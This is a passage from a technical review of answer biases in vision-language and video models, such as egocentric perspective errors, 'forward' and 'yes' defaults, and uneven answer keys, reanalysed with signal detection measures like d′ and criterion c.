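LLaVA-1.5-13B, which Leonard and Murray tested in January 2026, is the clearest example of a model following a wrong rule. It got every aligned item (where the figure's left and right match the viewer's) right and every unaligned item wrong. A model that always gave the same answer would have scored about 50% on both groups.

Leonard and Murray then added new tokens to the model's vocabulary and trained it to write them and reason from them to an answer. "Embodiment" tokens record where a person's shoulders and hips are in the picture, followed by one of eight directions for the body. After training with body positions from a public photograph collection, the model scored 95% on both aligned and unaligned items. A version that received the same information in ordinary words scored 80% on aligned items and 85% on unaligned ones. With "rotation"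 tokens, which give the position and direction of each object and also work for animals and furniture, the model scored 100% and 80%. The scores for each prompt move in steps of ten points, which suggests that there were only about ten items of each kind.

This training may have taught LLaVA the mirror rule. If a person's right shoulder appears to the right of the left one, the person is facing away and the item counts as aligned; otherwise it counts as unaligned. When the cube is at the figure's side, this is enough to answer correctly at every angle except 90°. The researchers attribute a remaining failure of the rotation tokens to the model mistaking a figure at 120° for one at a nearby aligned angle. A mirror rule makes this kind of error near the angle where its answer switches.

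Results on ordinary photographs were more mixed. With embodiment tokens, accuracy rose from 14% to 86% on unaligned photographs but fell from 83% to 58% on aligned ones, so some of the gain may come from the model swapping too readily. The sum of the two accuracies minus 1, calculated as for the discrimination score, is 0 if the model's tendency to swap doesn't depend on the figure's direction. It was −0.03 before training and 0.44 after, so the model had learned to take direction into account. Judging by the percentages, the fall on aligned photographs was probably three pictures out of twelve.

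### "East" as an answer to an open question

*Beyond Recognition* (Góral, Ziarko and colleagues, 2025) found a fixed answer in a test that did not force a choice. The researchers photographed LEGO figures, each with one object, and asked nine models which way the figure was facing if the top of the image was north. The question mentioned the four compass directions, but the models could reply in free text.

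GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from April 2024, answered only "east" or "south" on the full set of 144 pictures. The researchers then tried to correct this bias, using 36 pictures. When they took the other object out of the scene, the model answered "east" 31 times. When they marked N, S, E and W on the image, it still answered "east" 27 times. With these marks, only about a third of its answers were correct, so at least 14 of the 27 "east" answers were wrong. Enlarging the figure made little difference. The model also answered "east" for all eight photographs of a real person.

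Góral and colleagues also broke down the models' answers by correct answer, which the appendix to the rotating-figure study does not do. An egocentric or mirrored reading would produce different answers for figures facing different ways, but GPT-4-Turbo tended to answer "east" whichever way the figure faced. Claude 3 Sonnet nearly always answered "west", and Llama 3.2 11B mostly answered "south". These words appear at different places in the question's list of directions, so a shared preference for one position can't explain all three defaults. GPT-4o leaned toward "east", which would make left-facing figures harder. Prunty and colleagues found the opposite weakness in a later version of GPT-4o, so the same default is unlikely to explain both results.

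Some of these habits scored higher than others under the answer key. Some figures faced diagonally and had two acceptable answers. Based on the published shares, always answering "south" would score 42%, while always answering "north", "east" or "west" would score 25%. Llama's score of 39% against Claude's 30% therefore doesn't show that Llama read the figures better.

A model that rejects some questions can also score below 50% on a balanced yes/no test without using a reversed rule. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 39% when asked whether the figure could see the object, but it rejected the question in 39 of the 144 cases, for example because a toy cannot see. With those counted as wrong, guessing on the remaining 105 would have produced a score of about 36%.

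### FlipSet and the order of the options

*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FlipSet, a test that makes a wrong rule easier to recognise by offering four answers. A picture shows a card printed with, for example, "81", and a toy monkey on the other side of it. The model must choose what the monkey sees. The correct option is "18", which is "81" turned upside down. The other options are "81", the egocentric answer; "78", which resembles the correct answer; and "87", which is unrelated. The test has 28 cards, each with the options in 12 different orders.

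Across 103 models, 75.88% of all answers were egocentric and 8.96% were correct. (The paper's abstract loosely describes the 75.88% as a share of errors, but the egocentric share of errors is 83%.) A preference for a particular word can't explain this result, because the egocentric option is "81" on one card and "nod" on another. Random guessing would have picked the egocentric option only a quarter of the time.

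A preference for one letter could explain some of the egocentric answers. Wang and colleagues write that each type of answer appears equally often in each position, but in the 12 orders they list, only the correct option and the one that resembles it do. The egocentric option comes first in six orders, second in four, third in two and never last. A model that always chose "A" would therefore score 25% correct and 50% egocentric. Two of the 103 models, Falcon and OmniLMM, have exactly those scores. OpenFlamingo, with 25.6% correct and 17.6% egocentric, is close to the 25% and 16.7% that always choosing "C" would give. These three models may have chosen a letter by default, regardless of the monkey. Counting the letters they chose would show whether they did.

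The egocentric reading still holds for most of the models, because always choosing the same letter can produce at most 50% egocentric answers, and many model families were above 80%. The low accuracy is less certain evidence of poor perspective-taking. The answer scored as correct is the upside-down string, but the monkey is behind an upright card and would see a blank back or, if the print showed through, a mirror image. A model that correctly inferred the monkey's view would have no matching option to choose.

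### Newer models

Models from mid-2026 still do much worse on questions asked from another viewpoint than on those asked from the camera's. In *LeRF*, Xiao, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6 and two settings of Claude Sonnet 5 on a benchmark that separates the two kinds of question. All four scored 80% to 84% from the camera's view, but 43% to 56% from the position of someone or something in the picture. On another benchmark's questions about where objects lay relative to a person, the two GPT-5.6 versions scored 70% and 77%, and the two Claude Sonnet 5 settings scored 51% and 60%.

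Xiao and colleagues describe such failures as defaulting to the camera viewpoint, and the gap between the two kinds of question is consistent with this. But they report only overall accuracy, which doesn't show whether the wrong answers match the camera's view, as they would under an egocentric rule, or repeat the same word, as they would with a default answer.

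## Forward or backward: video tests in which models mostly give one answer

Film of a glass falling and shattering looks wrong in reverse. This allows a simple two-option test for models that accept video, in which the model sees a short clip and must say whether it is playing forward or backward. A clip and its reversal are a flip pair, meaning two items that differ in one controlled respect, here the order of the frames. Both contain the same frames, so a model has to use the order to tell them apart. Showing every clip both ways also makes each answer correct half the time.

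*Which Way Does Time Flow?* (Matta, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this kind, AoT-PsyPhyBENCH ("AoT" stands for "arrow of time"). It has 212 clips, each played forward and backward, for a total of 424 videos. The researchers told eleven models from 2024 and 2025 to end their answers with F for forward or B for backward. With no worked examples in the prompt, the best model, GPT-4.1, scored 60.1%, and several scored within one percentage point of 50%.

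### People lean toward "forward" too

The clips come from an experiment by Hanyu, Watanabe and Kitazawa (2023), *Ready to detect a reversal of time's arrow*. Ten people watched 360 three-second clips of everyday scenes, once in each direction, and pressed a button as soon as they had decided which way the clip was playing. They misjudged 9% of the forward clips and 39% of the reversed ones. Their overall d′ was 1.7, so they could usually tell the directions apart, but they needed more evidence to answer "backward" than "forward".

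Matta and colleagues left out clips of back-and-forth motion, which often look natural in either direction. They kept clips on which people largely agreed, showing events such as falling, scattering and cutting. People judged these correctly 89.2% of the time, but a new group would probably score somewhat lower, because the same ten people's answers helped to select the clips. People still leaned towards answering "forward" on the selected clips. The published scores imply that they were right about roughly 98% of the forward videos and 80% of the reversed ones.

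People also saw many more frames than most of the models did. In *Recognising the dynamic form of fire*, observers judged the direction of clips of a hearth fire. Their accuracy fell to chance when the picture changed only ten times per second, and they wrongly answered "forward" more often than "backward". Matta and colleagues gave most open models two frames per second and the commercial models four. But GPT-4.1 reached only 60.6% even with all 30 frames per second, so sparse frames don't explain its low score.

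### From F1 scores to hits and false alarms

GPT-4o called 87% of the videos forward, and QVQ-72B-Preview, an open reasoning model, called all of them forward. Judging by its scores, Cosmos-Reason1-7B instead answered "backward" about 80% of the time. Its developers had trained it on about 30,000 pairs of forward and reversed clips, and Matta and colleagues think this training made it favor that answer.

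Qwen2-VL-7B scored exactly 50.0%, with an F1 of 0 for "backward". F1 combines two shares. For "forward", precision is the share of "forward" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of forward videos that the model calls forward. F1 is their harmonic mean, which equals

F1 = 2 × correct "forward" answers / (2 × correct "forward" answers + all errors)

A model that always says "forward" has an F1 of 2/3 for "forward" and 0 for "backward", and these are Qwen2-VL-7B's scores.

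Matta and colleagues' table gives accuracy and F1 but not hit and false-alarm rates. On a balanced test, though, we can work those out. Let a be accuracy and f the F1 for "forward", and count "forward" as a hit on a forward video and a false alarm on a reversed one. If every answer is one of the two options, then

H = f(1 − a)/(1 − f)

F = H − (2a − 1)

For GPT-4o, a is 0.526 and f is 0.654, so H = 0.654 × 0.474/0.346 ≈ 0.90 and F ≈ 0.84. Their average, 87%, matches the published share of "forward" answers. The z values of H and F are 1.26 and 1.01, so d′ is about 0.25 and c is about −1.13. The low d′ means that GPT-4o barely distinguished the two kinds of video, and the strongly negative c means that it had a strong bias toward answering "forward".

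The same calculation gives the other rows below. The last column shows the accuracy each model would have with a neutral cut-off and the same d′, if the equal-variance assumption holds.

| Model | H | F | Accuracy | d′ | c | Accuracy with neutral cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 60.1% | 0.52 | −0.17 | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.77 | 0.58 | 59.9% | 0.56 | −0.47 | 61% |
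| GPT-5 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 56.1% | 0.79 | −1.40 | 65% |
| o4-mini | 0.91 | 0.79 | 56.1% | 0.53 | −1.06 | 60% |
| o3 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 55.2% | 0.50 | −1.14 | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.84 | 52.6% | 0.25 | −1.13 | 55% |
| Cosmos-Reason1-7B | 0.22 | 0.18 | 52.1% | 0.15 | 0.86 | 53% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50.0% | 0 | −2.83 | 50% |

Both of Qwen2-VL-7B's rates are 1, so its row uses the correction for extreme rates. This changes 212/212 to 212.5/213, or 0.998, which gives a d′ of 0 and a c of −2.83.

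The choice of correction matters most when there are few answers. Hanyu and colleagues replaced rates of 0 and 1 with 0.01 and 0.99, which gives a d′ of 4.65 for each of the 66 clips that all ten people judged correctly in both directions. The correction used for Qwen2-VL-7B would give 3.38 for the same answers.

### A lower score on a balanced test

GPT-5 scored four points below GPT-4.1 but had a higher d′. By this measure, GPT-5 separated the two kinds of video better, and its strong default lowered its accuracy by about nine points, a loss that balancing the answer key can't prevent.

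The reversal in ranking is well within the margin of error. A standard approximation for the standard error of d′, with n videos of each kind, is

SE² = H(1 − H)/(n φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F)/(n φ(z(F))²)

where φ is the height of the normal curve. With n = 212, the standard error is about 0.19 for GPT-5 and 0.12 for GPT-4.1. The difference in d′ is 0.27 and its standard error is 0.23, so it could easily be chance. GPT-4.1's lead in accuracy is no more secure, at 4.0 points with a standard error of 2.8. These figures treat the two models' results as independent, although both saw the same videos. Matta and colleagues released the models' outputs, so a comparison video by video is possible and might be more precise.

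The ranking also depends on whether the evidence is graded, as d′ assumes. Suppose instead that GPT-5 recognised the direction of 12% of the videos with certainty and said "forward" on 96% of the rest. This would produce the same hit and false-alarm rates as those observed, but its default would not have lowered its accuracy. Under this assumption, GPT-4.1 would be the better model, because it would have recognised 20%.

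A lean toward "forward" is sensible outside the test, where nearly all video plays forward. GPT-5's criterion would be ideal, by the formula for the best cut-off, if about 75% of the videos ran forward. For the people in Hanyu and colleagues' experiment, the figure is about 70%. The prompt for the models said that videos could play in either direction but didn't give the proportions.

### Fine-tuning, worked examples and longer reasoning

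Matta and colleagues tried to improve two Qwen models by fine-tuning them, or training them further on examples of the task. Each training clip appeared once forward and once reversed. Judging from its scores, Qwen2-VL-7B answered "forward" 100% of the time before training, 92% after 1,000 examples, 56% after 3,000 and 75% after 5,000. Its accuracy stayed between 49% and 51% throughout, so training changed how often it gave each answer without improving its ability to tell forward clips from reversed ones.

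Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later found a similar result on a different question in *ORDO*, where they trained Qwen3.5-9B on questions about motion. When asked about an object's speed, the original model answered "accelerating" or "decelerating" on only 9% of the questions. Training on clips with their frames shuffled raised this to 66%, but the model then picked the right one of the two only 55% of the time. Training on the same clips with the frames in order raised it to 67%, and the model was right 96% of the time. A more even spread of answers is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to see the difference.

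Worked examples in the prompt often made models favour one answer even more. With two examples, GPT-4o's F1 for "backward" fell from 24.9 to 4.6, which means it recognised only about 5 of 210 reversed videos. GPT-4.1's score fell from 60% to 56%, while GPT-5's rose by about a point.

Matta and colleagues also concluded that reasoning amplifies the bias. Their results for Qwen2.5-VL-72B support this, since its F1 for "backward" fell from 18.7 to about 4 or 5 when the worked examples included written reasoning. The evidence from the commercial models is weaker. As reasoning effort rose from low to high, GPT-5's share of "forward" answers rose from 86% to 91%, and its accuracy fell from 57.8% to 56.4%. But its d′ did not fall (it rose from 0.74 to 0.94, which is within the margin of error), so the lower accuracy may come entirely from a stronger bias toward "forward". Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy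 fell from 61.1% to 58.7%, but its share of "forward" answers stayed between 67% and 69%. Its F1 for "backward" fell too, which shows that F1 can change without any real change in the bias.

More reasoning helps in some other tests of motion. Luan and colleagues found that letting Qwen3.5-9B reason before answering raised its average score on four motion benchmarks by 3.3 points, although its score on one fell by 2.6 points. None of the four is simply a test of judging whether a clip runs forward or backward.

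### The word "forward" or the expected event

Matta and colleagues' prompt always listed F first, and F always meant forward. The answers would therefore look the same whether a model favoured the letter, its position or the more familiar course of events.

*What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (Rahman, 2026) reports evidence for the third explanation. Seven open models, including versions of Qwen3-VL and Molmo2, answered questions about what happened in reversed clips, such as which way a colour changed. The options didn't have to contain the word "forward". If errors were random, about 37% of them would have matched what happens when the clip plays forward. For six of the seven models, 59% to 75% did. These models tended to report the usual event even when shown its reversal, so a preference for one word can't be the whole explanation. This doesn't rule out an additional preference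 for the letter F in the earlier test.

When each flip pair is scored as a single item, a model that always gives the same answer scores 0%, whichever answer it is. *From Priors to Perception* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this method, counting a pair as correct only if the model judges both videos correctly. Random guessing scores 25% on average. In one category, the second video reversed cause and effect, and the model had to say whether each video was physically possible. GPT-4o got 3 of 17 pairs right, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 6 and Qwen3-VL-8B got 1.

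Pair scoring, which requires a model to get both the forward and the reversed video right, penalizes a default answer more than accuracy does. On AoT-PsyPhyBENCH, GPT-5's published scores are consistent with 204 correct answers on forward videos and 34 on reversed ones, so it can have got at most 16% of the pairs right. GPT-4.1 must have got at least 20%.

### Training that improved discrimination

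Other training methods have done more than balance the two answers. Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025), in *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, found that nearly all the open models they tested gave the same answer to every video. These models scored 50.0% on one set of clips and 51.6% on another, in which one answer was correct slightly more often than the other. The researchers then developed ArrowRL, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model produces several responses and training favours those with higher rewards. Responses earn rewards for matching the correct answer and for differing from what the model says about the reversed video.

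ArrowRL raised Qwen2-VL-7B from 50.0% to 69.1% on the first set and from 51.6% to 72.6% on the second. A model with no information about direction would average 50% on a balanced test however often it favored one answer, so the first gain must reflect better discrimination. ArrowRL barely helped Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which rose to 51.4% and 54.8%. Across the whole benchmark, which also includes questions about captions and events, that model averaged 56.2% before training, 57.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data and 60.7% after ArrowRL.

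A rise in accuracy is harder to interpret on tests without flip pairs. Sadhu and Cooper (2026), in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL-8B on four-option questions about colliding objects. Its accuracy rose by 4.8 points with the video and by 10.5 points without any frames. The gain without frames can't have come from better perception; the model may have learned the answer format or which answers were common. Running a test without frames reveals such gains.

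Zhao and colleagues trained the models on both members of each pair in the same update and taught them to describe each video before judging it. On the 17 cause-and-effect pairs, InternVL2.5-8B rose from 0 correct to 11, and VideoLLaMA3-7B from 0 to 8.

The largest improvement on AoT-PsyPhyBENCH came from changing the model's design. In most video models, an encoder turns the frames into numerical representations, and a projector converts these into a form the language model can use. Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, tested encoders separately by training a small classifier on their output. The classifier reached only about 50% accuracy with encoders that process frames mostly one at a time, including those of Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, and 88.8% with the best encoder designed for video. But a complete model built on another video encoder scored 50.0%, even after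 fine-tuning on the task, because its projector lost the information about time.

Han and colleagues therefore combined a video encoder with a projector that kept the frames' representations separate and in order. Their best model, trained on forward and reversed clips, scored 98.1%, compared with 89.2% for humans. The same design without that training scored 50.7%. Some of the training clips came from the large collection that also supplied the test clips, but familiarity with that collection can't explain most of the gain, because an earlier version trained on clips from a different collection scored 95.1%. A model that scores 98.1% can have only a slight default, since A1 and A2 can differ by at most about four points.

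Researchers disagree about where models lose information about a video's direction. Han and colleagues could not recover direction from Qwen2.5-VL's encoder. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) recovered it from early stages of the 7B version of that model but not from the last layers. They concluded that the model's expectations override the visual evidence. The two groups used different clips and classifiers, which may explain the disagreement. If the second group is right, a model could mostly give one answer and still contain usable evidence about direction.

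Luan and colleagues found that a classifier could tell "accelerating" from "decelerating" with 84% accuracy from the middle layers of Qwen3.5-9B, but the model itself chose correctly only 52% of the time. After training on ordered clips, the model chose correctly 90% of the time.

In the same experiments, ordinary training on forward and reversed clips still failed with this newer model and with Qwen3-VL-8B, and the training error stayed at the level of guessing. This may be partly because the clips showed steady motion, which can look equally natural in both directions.

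## Answering "yes" when asked whether something is in the picture

A model asked whether an object is in a picture must also choose between two answers, and several early models that accept pictures said "yes" almost every time. Li, Du and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* with a test called POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation). It measures object hallucination, which means reporting objects that a picture doesn't contain. The usual version uses 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a public collection in which people marked 80 kinds of object. The model answers six questions about each photograph, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Three of the six objects are present and three are absent, so "yes" is correct half the time.

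When the researchers chose the absent objects at random, mPLUG-Owl answered "yes" to 96.2% of the questions, LLaVA to 95.4% and MultiModal-GPT to 99.97%, or all but one of 3,000. Their accuracies were 53.3%, 54.4% and 50.0%. But POPE's main measure is F1 for "yes", which is 66.7% for a model that always answers "yes". The three models scored 68.1%, 68.7% and 66.7%, which could easily be mistaken for moderate skill.

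LLaVA had some ability to tell present objects from absent ones. Its published scores imply that it missed only 3 of the 1,500 present objects and correctly rejected about 9% of the absent ones, which gives d′ ≈ 1.5 and c ≈ −2.1. With the same evidence and a neutral cut-off, it would have scored about 78%, if the equal-variance assumption holds for a cut-off as extreme as LLaVA's.

### Absent objects that fit the scene

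POPE chooses absent objects in three ways. The random version picks from all absent objects, the popular version picks those most common in the collection, and the adversarial version picks those that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture. In an example from *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), the picture shows a person, a chair and a dining table. The random question is about an airplane, the popular one about a car and the adversarial one about a couch.

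Li and colleagues had reason to expect the couch to be the hardest. They first asked four models to describe pictures freely and counted the objects the models invented. In pictures with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the invented objects were among the ten kinds that most often appear with one. If the models had invented objects at random from the 80 kinds, those ten would have made up an eighth. Much of the models' training data came from MSCOCO, where they could have learned which objects go together. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) likewise calls the adversarial version the greatest challenge because it targets reliance on language priors, or expectations that don't come from the picture.

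*RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) reports that InternVL2.5-26B, a later open model, wrongly answered "yes" for 4% of the absent objects in the random version, 15% in the popular version and 24% in the adversarial version. All three versions use the same questions about present objects, and the model answered 93.5% of those correctly. Its overall share of "yes" answers rose from 49% in the random version to 59% in the adversarial version.

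A high share of "yes" answers on the adversarial version can come from harder questions as well as from a default answer. By the usual formula, the model's criterion c fell from 0.12 to −0.40, which would normally suggest that it had become more biased towards "yes". But c is measured from a midpoint that shifts when the absent objects are plausible, so c can fall even if the model's cut-off stays the same.

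### Mistakes in POPE's answer key

Label errors can also affect which answer a model appears to lean toward. Neuhaus and Hein had two people check every POPE label. Of the objects listed as present, 9.3% were absent and 13.8% were ambiguous. Of those listed as absent, 1.7% were present and 4.3% were ambiguous. A typical mistake was a scooter labelled as a motorcycle. A model that correctly answered "no" when asked about a motorcycle was marked wrong, which made it seem to lean toward "no".

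In a test of 17 open models available by early 2025, the models answered "yes" to between 40% and 58% of the original questions, far less often than the models of 2023, and 12 of the 17 answered "yes" less than half the time. Once the wrong labels are corrected and the ambiguous questions removed, "yes" is the right answer to about 43% of the questions. By that standard, 11 of the 17 answered "yes" too often, though some only slightly.

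The F1 rankings also changed, with InternVL2.5-26B falling from first to tenth and Ovis2-4B rising from third to first. Plain accuracy is harder to compare because the corrected answer key no longer has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers.

### Two measures from HallusionBench

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *HALLUSIONBENCH*, wrote 1,129 yes/no questions about 346 images, of which people had edited 181, often so that the correct answer changed. They proposed two measures of a preference for "yes":

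d = share of answers that are "yes" − share of correct answers that are "yes"

r = wrong "yes" answers / all wrong answers

They treat a d near 0 and an r near 0.5 as signs of an unbiased model. Suppose "yes" is correct for 40 questions out of 100, and a model says "yes" to 36 of those and to 30 of the other 60. It says "yes" to 66% of the questions, so d is 0.66 − 0.40 = 0.26. Of its 34 mistakes, 30 are "yes" answers, so r is 30/34, or about 0.88.

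The first measure, d, can't distinguish a strong lean on a few hard questions from a weak lean on many. A model that makes two mistakes in a hundred, both "yes", has a d of 0.02. So does a model that makes 50 mistakes, 26 of them "yes". The second measure separates these models, with an r of 1 for one and 0.52 for the other, but gives no indication of how many mistakes there were. If every answer is "yes" or "no" and e is the share of wrong answers, then

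d = e(2r − 1)

so anyone who knows the accuracy and one of the measures can calculate the other. LLaVA-1.5, for example, was wrong 53% of the time with an r of 0.75. The formula gives a d of 0.265, and the published figure is 0.26.

Neither measure shows whether a model can recognize what is in a picture. A model that gets every answer backward on a balanced test has a d of 0 and an r of 0.5, the ideal values. Gemini Pro Vision came close, with a d of −0.02 and an r of 0.48, but answered only 37% of the questions correctly.

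An unbalanced answer key also changes the values an unbiased model should get. About 42% of HallusionBench's correct answers are "yes", and Guan and colleagues' random guesser had a d of 0.08 and an r of 0.57. GPT-4V's values were almost the same, at 0.058 and 0.58. Together with its 65% accuracy, these values imply that GPT-4V was right about equally often on questions whose correct answer was "yes" and those whose correct answer was "no", so its small excess of "yes" answers reflects the unbalanced key. LLaVA-1.5 leaned toward "yes", while InstructBLIP leaned toward "no", with a d of −0.13.

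### A key that was 62% "yes"

In *Q-BENCH+*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested models on the technical qualities of pictures, such as blur and lighting. They knew that some models tend to answer "yes", so they added questions with the answer "no", but "yes" was still correct for 62% of the yes/no questions they analysed. Always answering "yes" would have scored higher than four of the nine models in that analysis. All nine were more accurate when the correct answer was "yes". IDEFICS-Instruct got 89% of those questions right but only 13% of the questions where the correct answer was "no".

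The researchers corrected for the key by using balanced accuracy. This moved mPLUG-Owl from second place to fifth, because it was right on 96% of the "yes" questions and 27% of the "no" questions. Yet its d′, at 1.11, is the highest of the nine, slightly ahead of the 1.02 of the model that led on both kinds of accuracy. Balanced accuracy removed the advantage that the key gave mPLUG-Owl, but still penalised its extreme cut-off. (An uneven key rewards a fixed preference in same-or-different questions too.)

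### Attention and the "yes" default in LLaVA

Chan and colleagues looked for a cause inside LLaVA-1.5 7B, an open model from 2023. In each layer, every position in the input draws information from earlier positions, in proportions set by attention weights that add up to 1. The researchers divided the input into the system part (everything before the picture, including a start marker and standing instructions), the image and the question text. Earlier work had found that the system part often receives over 70% of the attention, with much of it going to tokens that carry little meaning.

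Their hypothesis is that this attention is largely wasted and leaves too little for both the image and the question. The model then relies on a coarse impression of its input, and when that doesn't settle the answer, it falls back on "yes". To test this, they set the system part's attention to zero in the last eight of the model's 32 layers and gave it to the other two parts in proportion to what they already had:

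new weight = old weight + system weight × old weight / (image weight + text weight)

If the weights were 70% system, 20% image and 10% text, the image would end up with 67% and the text with 33%.

The researchers used six benchmarks made of flip pairs, in which the two items differ slightly in the picture or the wording. BEAF removes objects from photographs, and NaturalBench pairs similar images. SugarCrepe and Winoground use nearly identical captions. HallusionBench and MME cover a wider range of questions.

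The published accuracy and share of "yes" (Y) are enough to recover the hit and false-alarm rates, if every answer was "yes" or "no":

H = [accuracy + Y − (1 − π)] / 2π

F = ½[1 + (Y − accuracy)/(1 − π)]

The table shows results before and after the intervention. The last two columns come from these formulas.

| Benchmark | "Yes" in key | "Yes" answers | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
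| BEAF | 34% | 45% → 33% | 83.7% → 88.4% | 85.7% → 86.6% | 2.21 → 2.30 |
| HallusionBench | 42% | 90% → 60% | 45.6% → 53.3% | 51.9% → 54.9% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| MME | 50% | 42% → 29% | 79.0% → 72.8% | 79.0% → 72.8% | 1.67 → 1.59 |
| NaturalBench | 50% | 86% → 67% | 60.2% → 66.0% | 60.2% → 66.0% | 1.05 → 0.93 |
| SugarCrepe | 50% | 92% → 86% | 57.5% → 62.8% | 57.5% → 62.8% | 1.60 → 1.55 |
| Winoground | 50% | 95% → 75% | 53.4% → 57.9% | 53.4% → 57.9% | 0.84 → 0.51 |

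Accuracy rose on every benchmark except MME, where the model already said "yes" too rarely. But most correct answers in BEAF are "no", so saying "no" more often accounts for almost four of the 4.7 points gained there. When the researchers redirected all the system attention to the question text instead, accuracy on HallusionBench reached 58.0%, compared with 57.8% for always answering "no".

The intervention suppressed "yes" selectively. The published scores imply that, across the 910 SugarCrepe pairs in this experiment, LLaVA gave different answers to the two questions in 139 pairs before the change and 240 after it. Both answers were correct in 138 of the 139 pairs before and 236 of the 240 after. If the additional "no" answers had fallen at random, only about half of the pairs that newly received different answers would have been correct.

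On the other hand, d′ barely rose on BEAF and HallusionBench and fell on the other four benchmarks. The simplest explanation is that the model already had evidence that favoured the right member of a pair, but its cut-off was so low that both members got a "yes". Raising the cut-off let this evidence affect the answers. (If the evidence is all-or-nothing, the higher balanced accuracy would instead mean that the model recognised more items.)

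Two further results from Chan and colleagues favour the cut-off explanation. NaturalBench also has questions with options A and B, and accuracy on those hardly changed (68.9% to 69.3%), although better perception of detail should have raised it too. When they asked whether a picture of strawberries on a pizza showed a normal scene, the intervention changed the model's answer from "yes" to "no", but the model described the picture as unusual in its explanation both times.

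On POPE, the same change lowered the hit rate from about 90% to 81% in all three versions. Accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.1% in the adversarial version, where the model had said "yes" too often, and fell from 90.4% to 88.7% in the random version, where it hadn't. Chan and colleagues attribute this to the fine detail the adversarial version requires, but a higher cut-off for saying "yes" would produce the same pattern. Discrimination may also have improved somewhat, since d′ rose slightly in every version (from 1.94 to 2.12 in the adversarial one).

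How well the remedy works also depends on the model. It worked similarly on LLaVA-NeXT 7B, but its effects on the larger LLaVA-1.5 13B were inconsistent, and it never improved accuracy by more than 0.5% on Qwen2-VL-7B. Wasted attention may therefore explain the tendency to answer "yes" in only some models.

### Text models that lean toward "no"

Some language models instead default to "no" when they answer factual questions without a picture. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) tested GPT-4o and three smaller open models, from Llama, Qwen and Mistral, on seven sets of questions. They first established whether each model knew the answer, believed a wrong answer or had no relevant knowledge. They then asked the questions in a yes/no format and as a choice between two written-out statements.

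Their measure starts from accuracy on "no" questions minus accuracy on "yes" questions, which is label pull with the sign reversed. They calculate this for both formats and take half the difference:

negative bias score = ½(Δ yes/no − Δ statements)

A model with a difference of 0.30 in the yes/no format and 0.10 with statements would score 0.10. Subtracting the second figure removes any lean that stays the same when the model no longer has to write "no". (Separating a preference for the word from a preference for agreeing takes further versions of the question.)

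The lean toward "no" was strongest where the models lacked knowledge, as one would expect of a default answer. On those questions, the negative bias score was positive in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and question set. Merely listing "(A) Yes" and "(B) No" as options usually reduced the lean, though not for Mistral. Supplying a relevant text reduced the score, while asking the models to reason step by step usually raised it.

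Adding "unanswerable" as a third option showed that Qwen had often answered "no" when it didn't know the answer. On questions where the correct answer was "yes" but Qwen lacked the knowledge to answer, it changed 94% of its "no" answers to "unanswerable", compared with 30% of its "yes" answers. But on questions where it did know the answer, it also changed 60% of its correct "no" answers to "unanswerable".

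## Same or different: how an uneven answer key rewards a fixed preference

A model asked whether two things match may conclude "different" most of the time, whatever the picture shows. In *Describe, Don't Decide*, Wu and Latecki (2026) asked eight open models 670 questions about whether two things in a photograph had the same color or material. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and ranged from LLaVA-1.5 (2023) to Qwen3.5 (2026). Five leaned toward "different" and three toward "same".

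The questions came from GQA, a public collection whose annotations list the color and material of each object. Some asked whether the two objects were the same and others whether they were different, so "yes" could mean either. Of the 670 pairs, 502 were different and only 168 were the same. A model that always concluded "different" would have scored 74.9%, while the eight models averaged 68.7%. This imbalance is hard to see from the share of questions whose correct answer was "yes", which was 44% in the full set of 957 comparison questions that included these 670.

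### How the key changes the ranking

Qwen3.5 had the highest score of the eight models, 79.1%, and also the strongest lean, toward "different". It was right on 97.0% of the different pairs but only 25.6% of the same pairs. InternVL3.5 leaned toward "same" and scored 57.9%. It was right on 51.8% of the different pairs and 76.2% of the same pairs. The last two columns show what these answers would score on other answer keys.

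| | Right on different pairs | Right on same pairs | Score, actual key (75% different) | Score, balanced key | Score, key 25% different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 97.0% | 25.6% | 79% | 61% | 43% |
| InternVL3.5 | 51.8% | 76.2% | 58% | 64% | 70% |
| Average of the eight models | 72.2% | 58.0% | 69% | 65% | 62% |
| Always "different" | 100% | 0% | 75% | 50% | 25% |

With the uneven key, Qwen3.5 scored about 18 points above its balanced accuracy and InternVL3.5 about 6 points below its own. Qwen3.5 scores higher than InternVL3.5 on any key with more than about 53% different pairs, and lower on any key with fewer. Collot and colleagues recommend the discrimination score partly because the proportions of the two kinds of item don't affect it. That score is 0.23 for Qwen3.5 and 0.28 for InternVL3.5.

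InternVL3.5 leads by only 2.7 points on the balanced key, with a standard error of about 2.6 if we treat the two models' answers as independent. Qwen3.5 still has the higher sensitivity, with a d′ of about 1.2 against InternVL3.5's 0.76, so rebalancing the key doesn't settle which model sees better.

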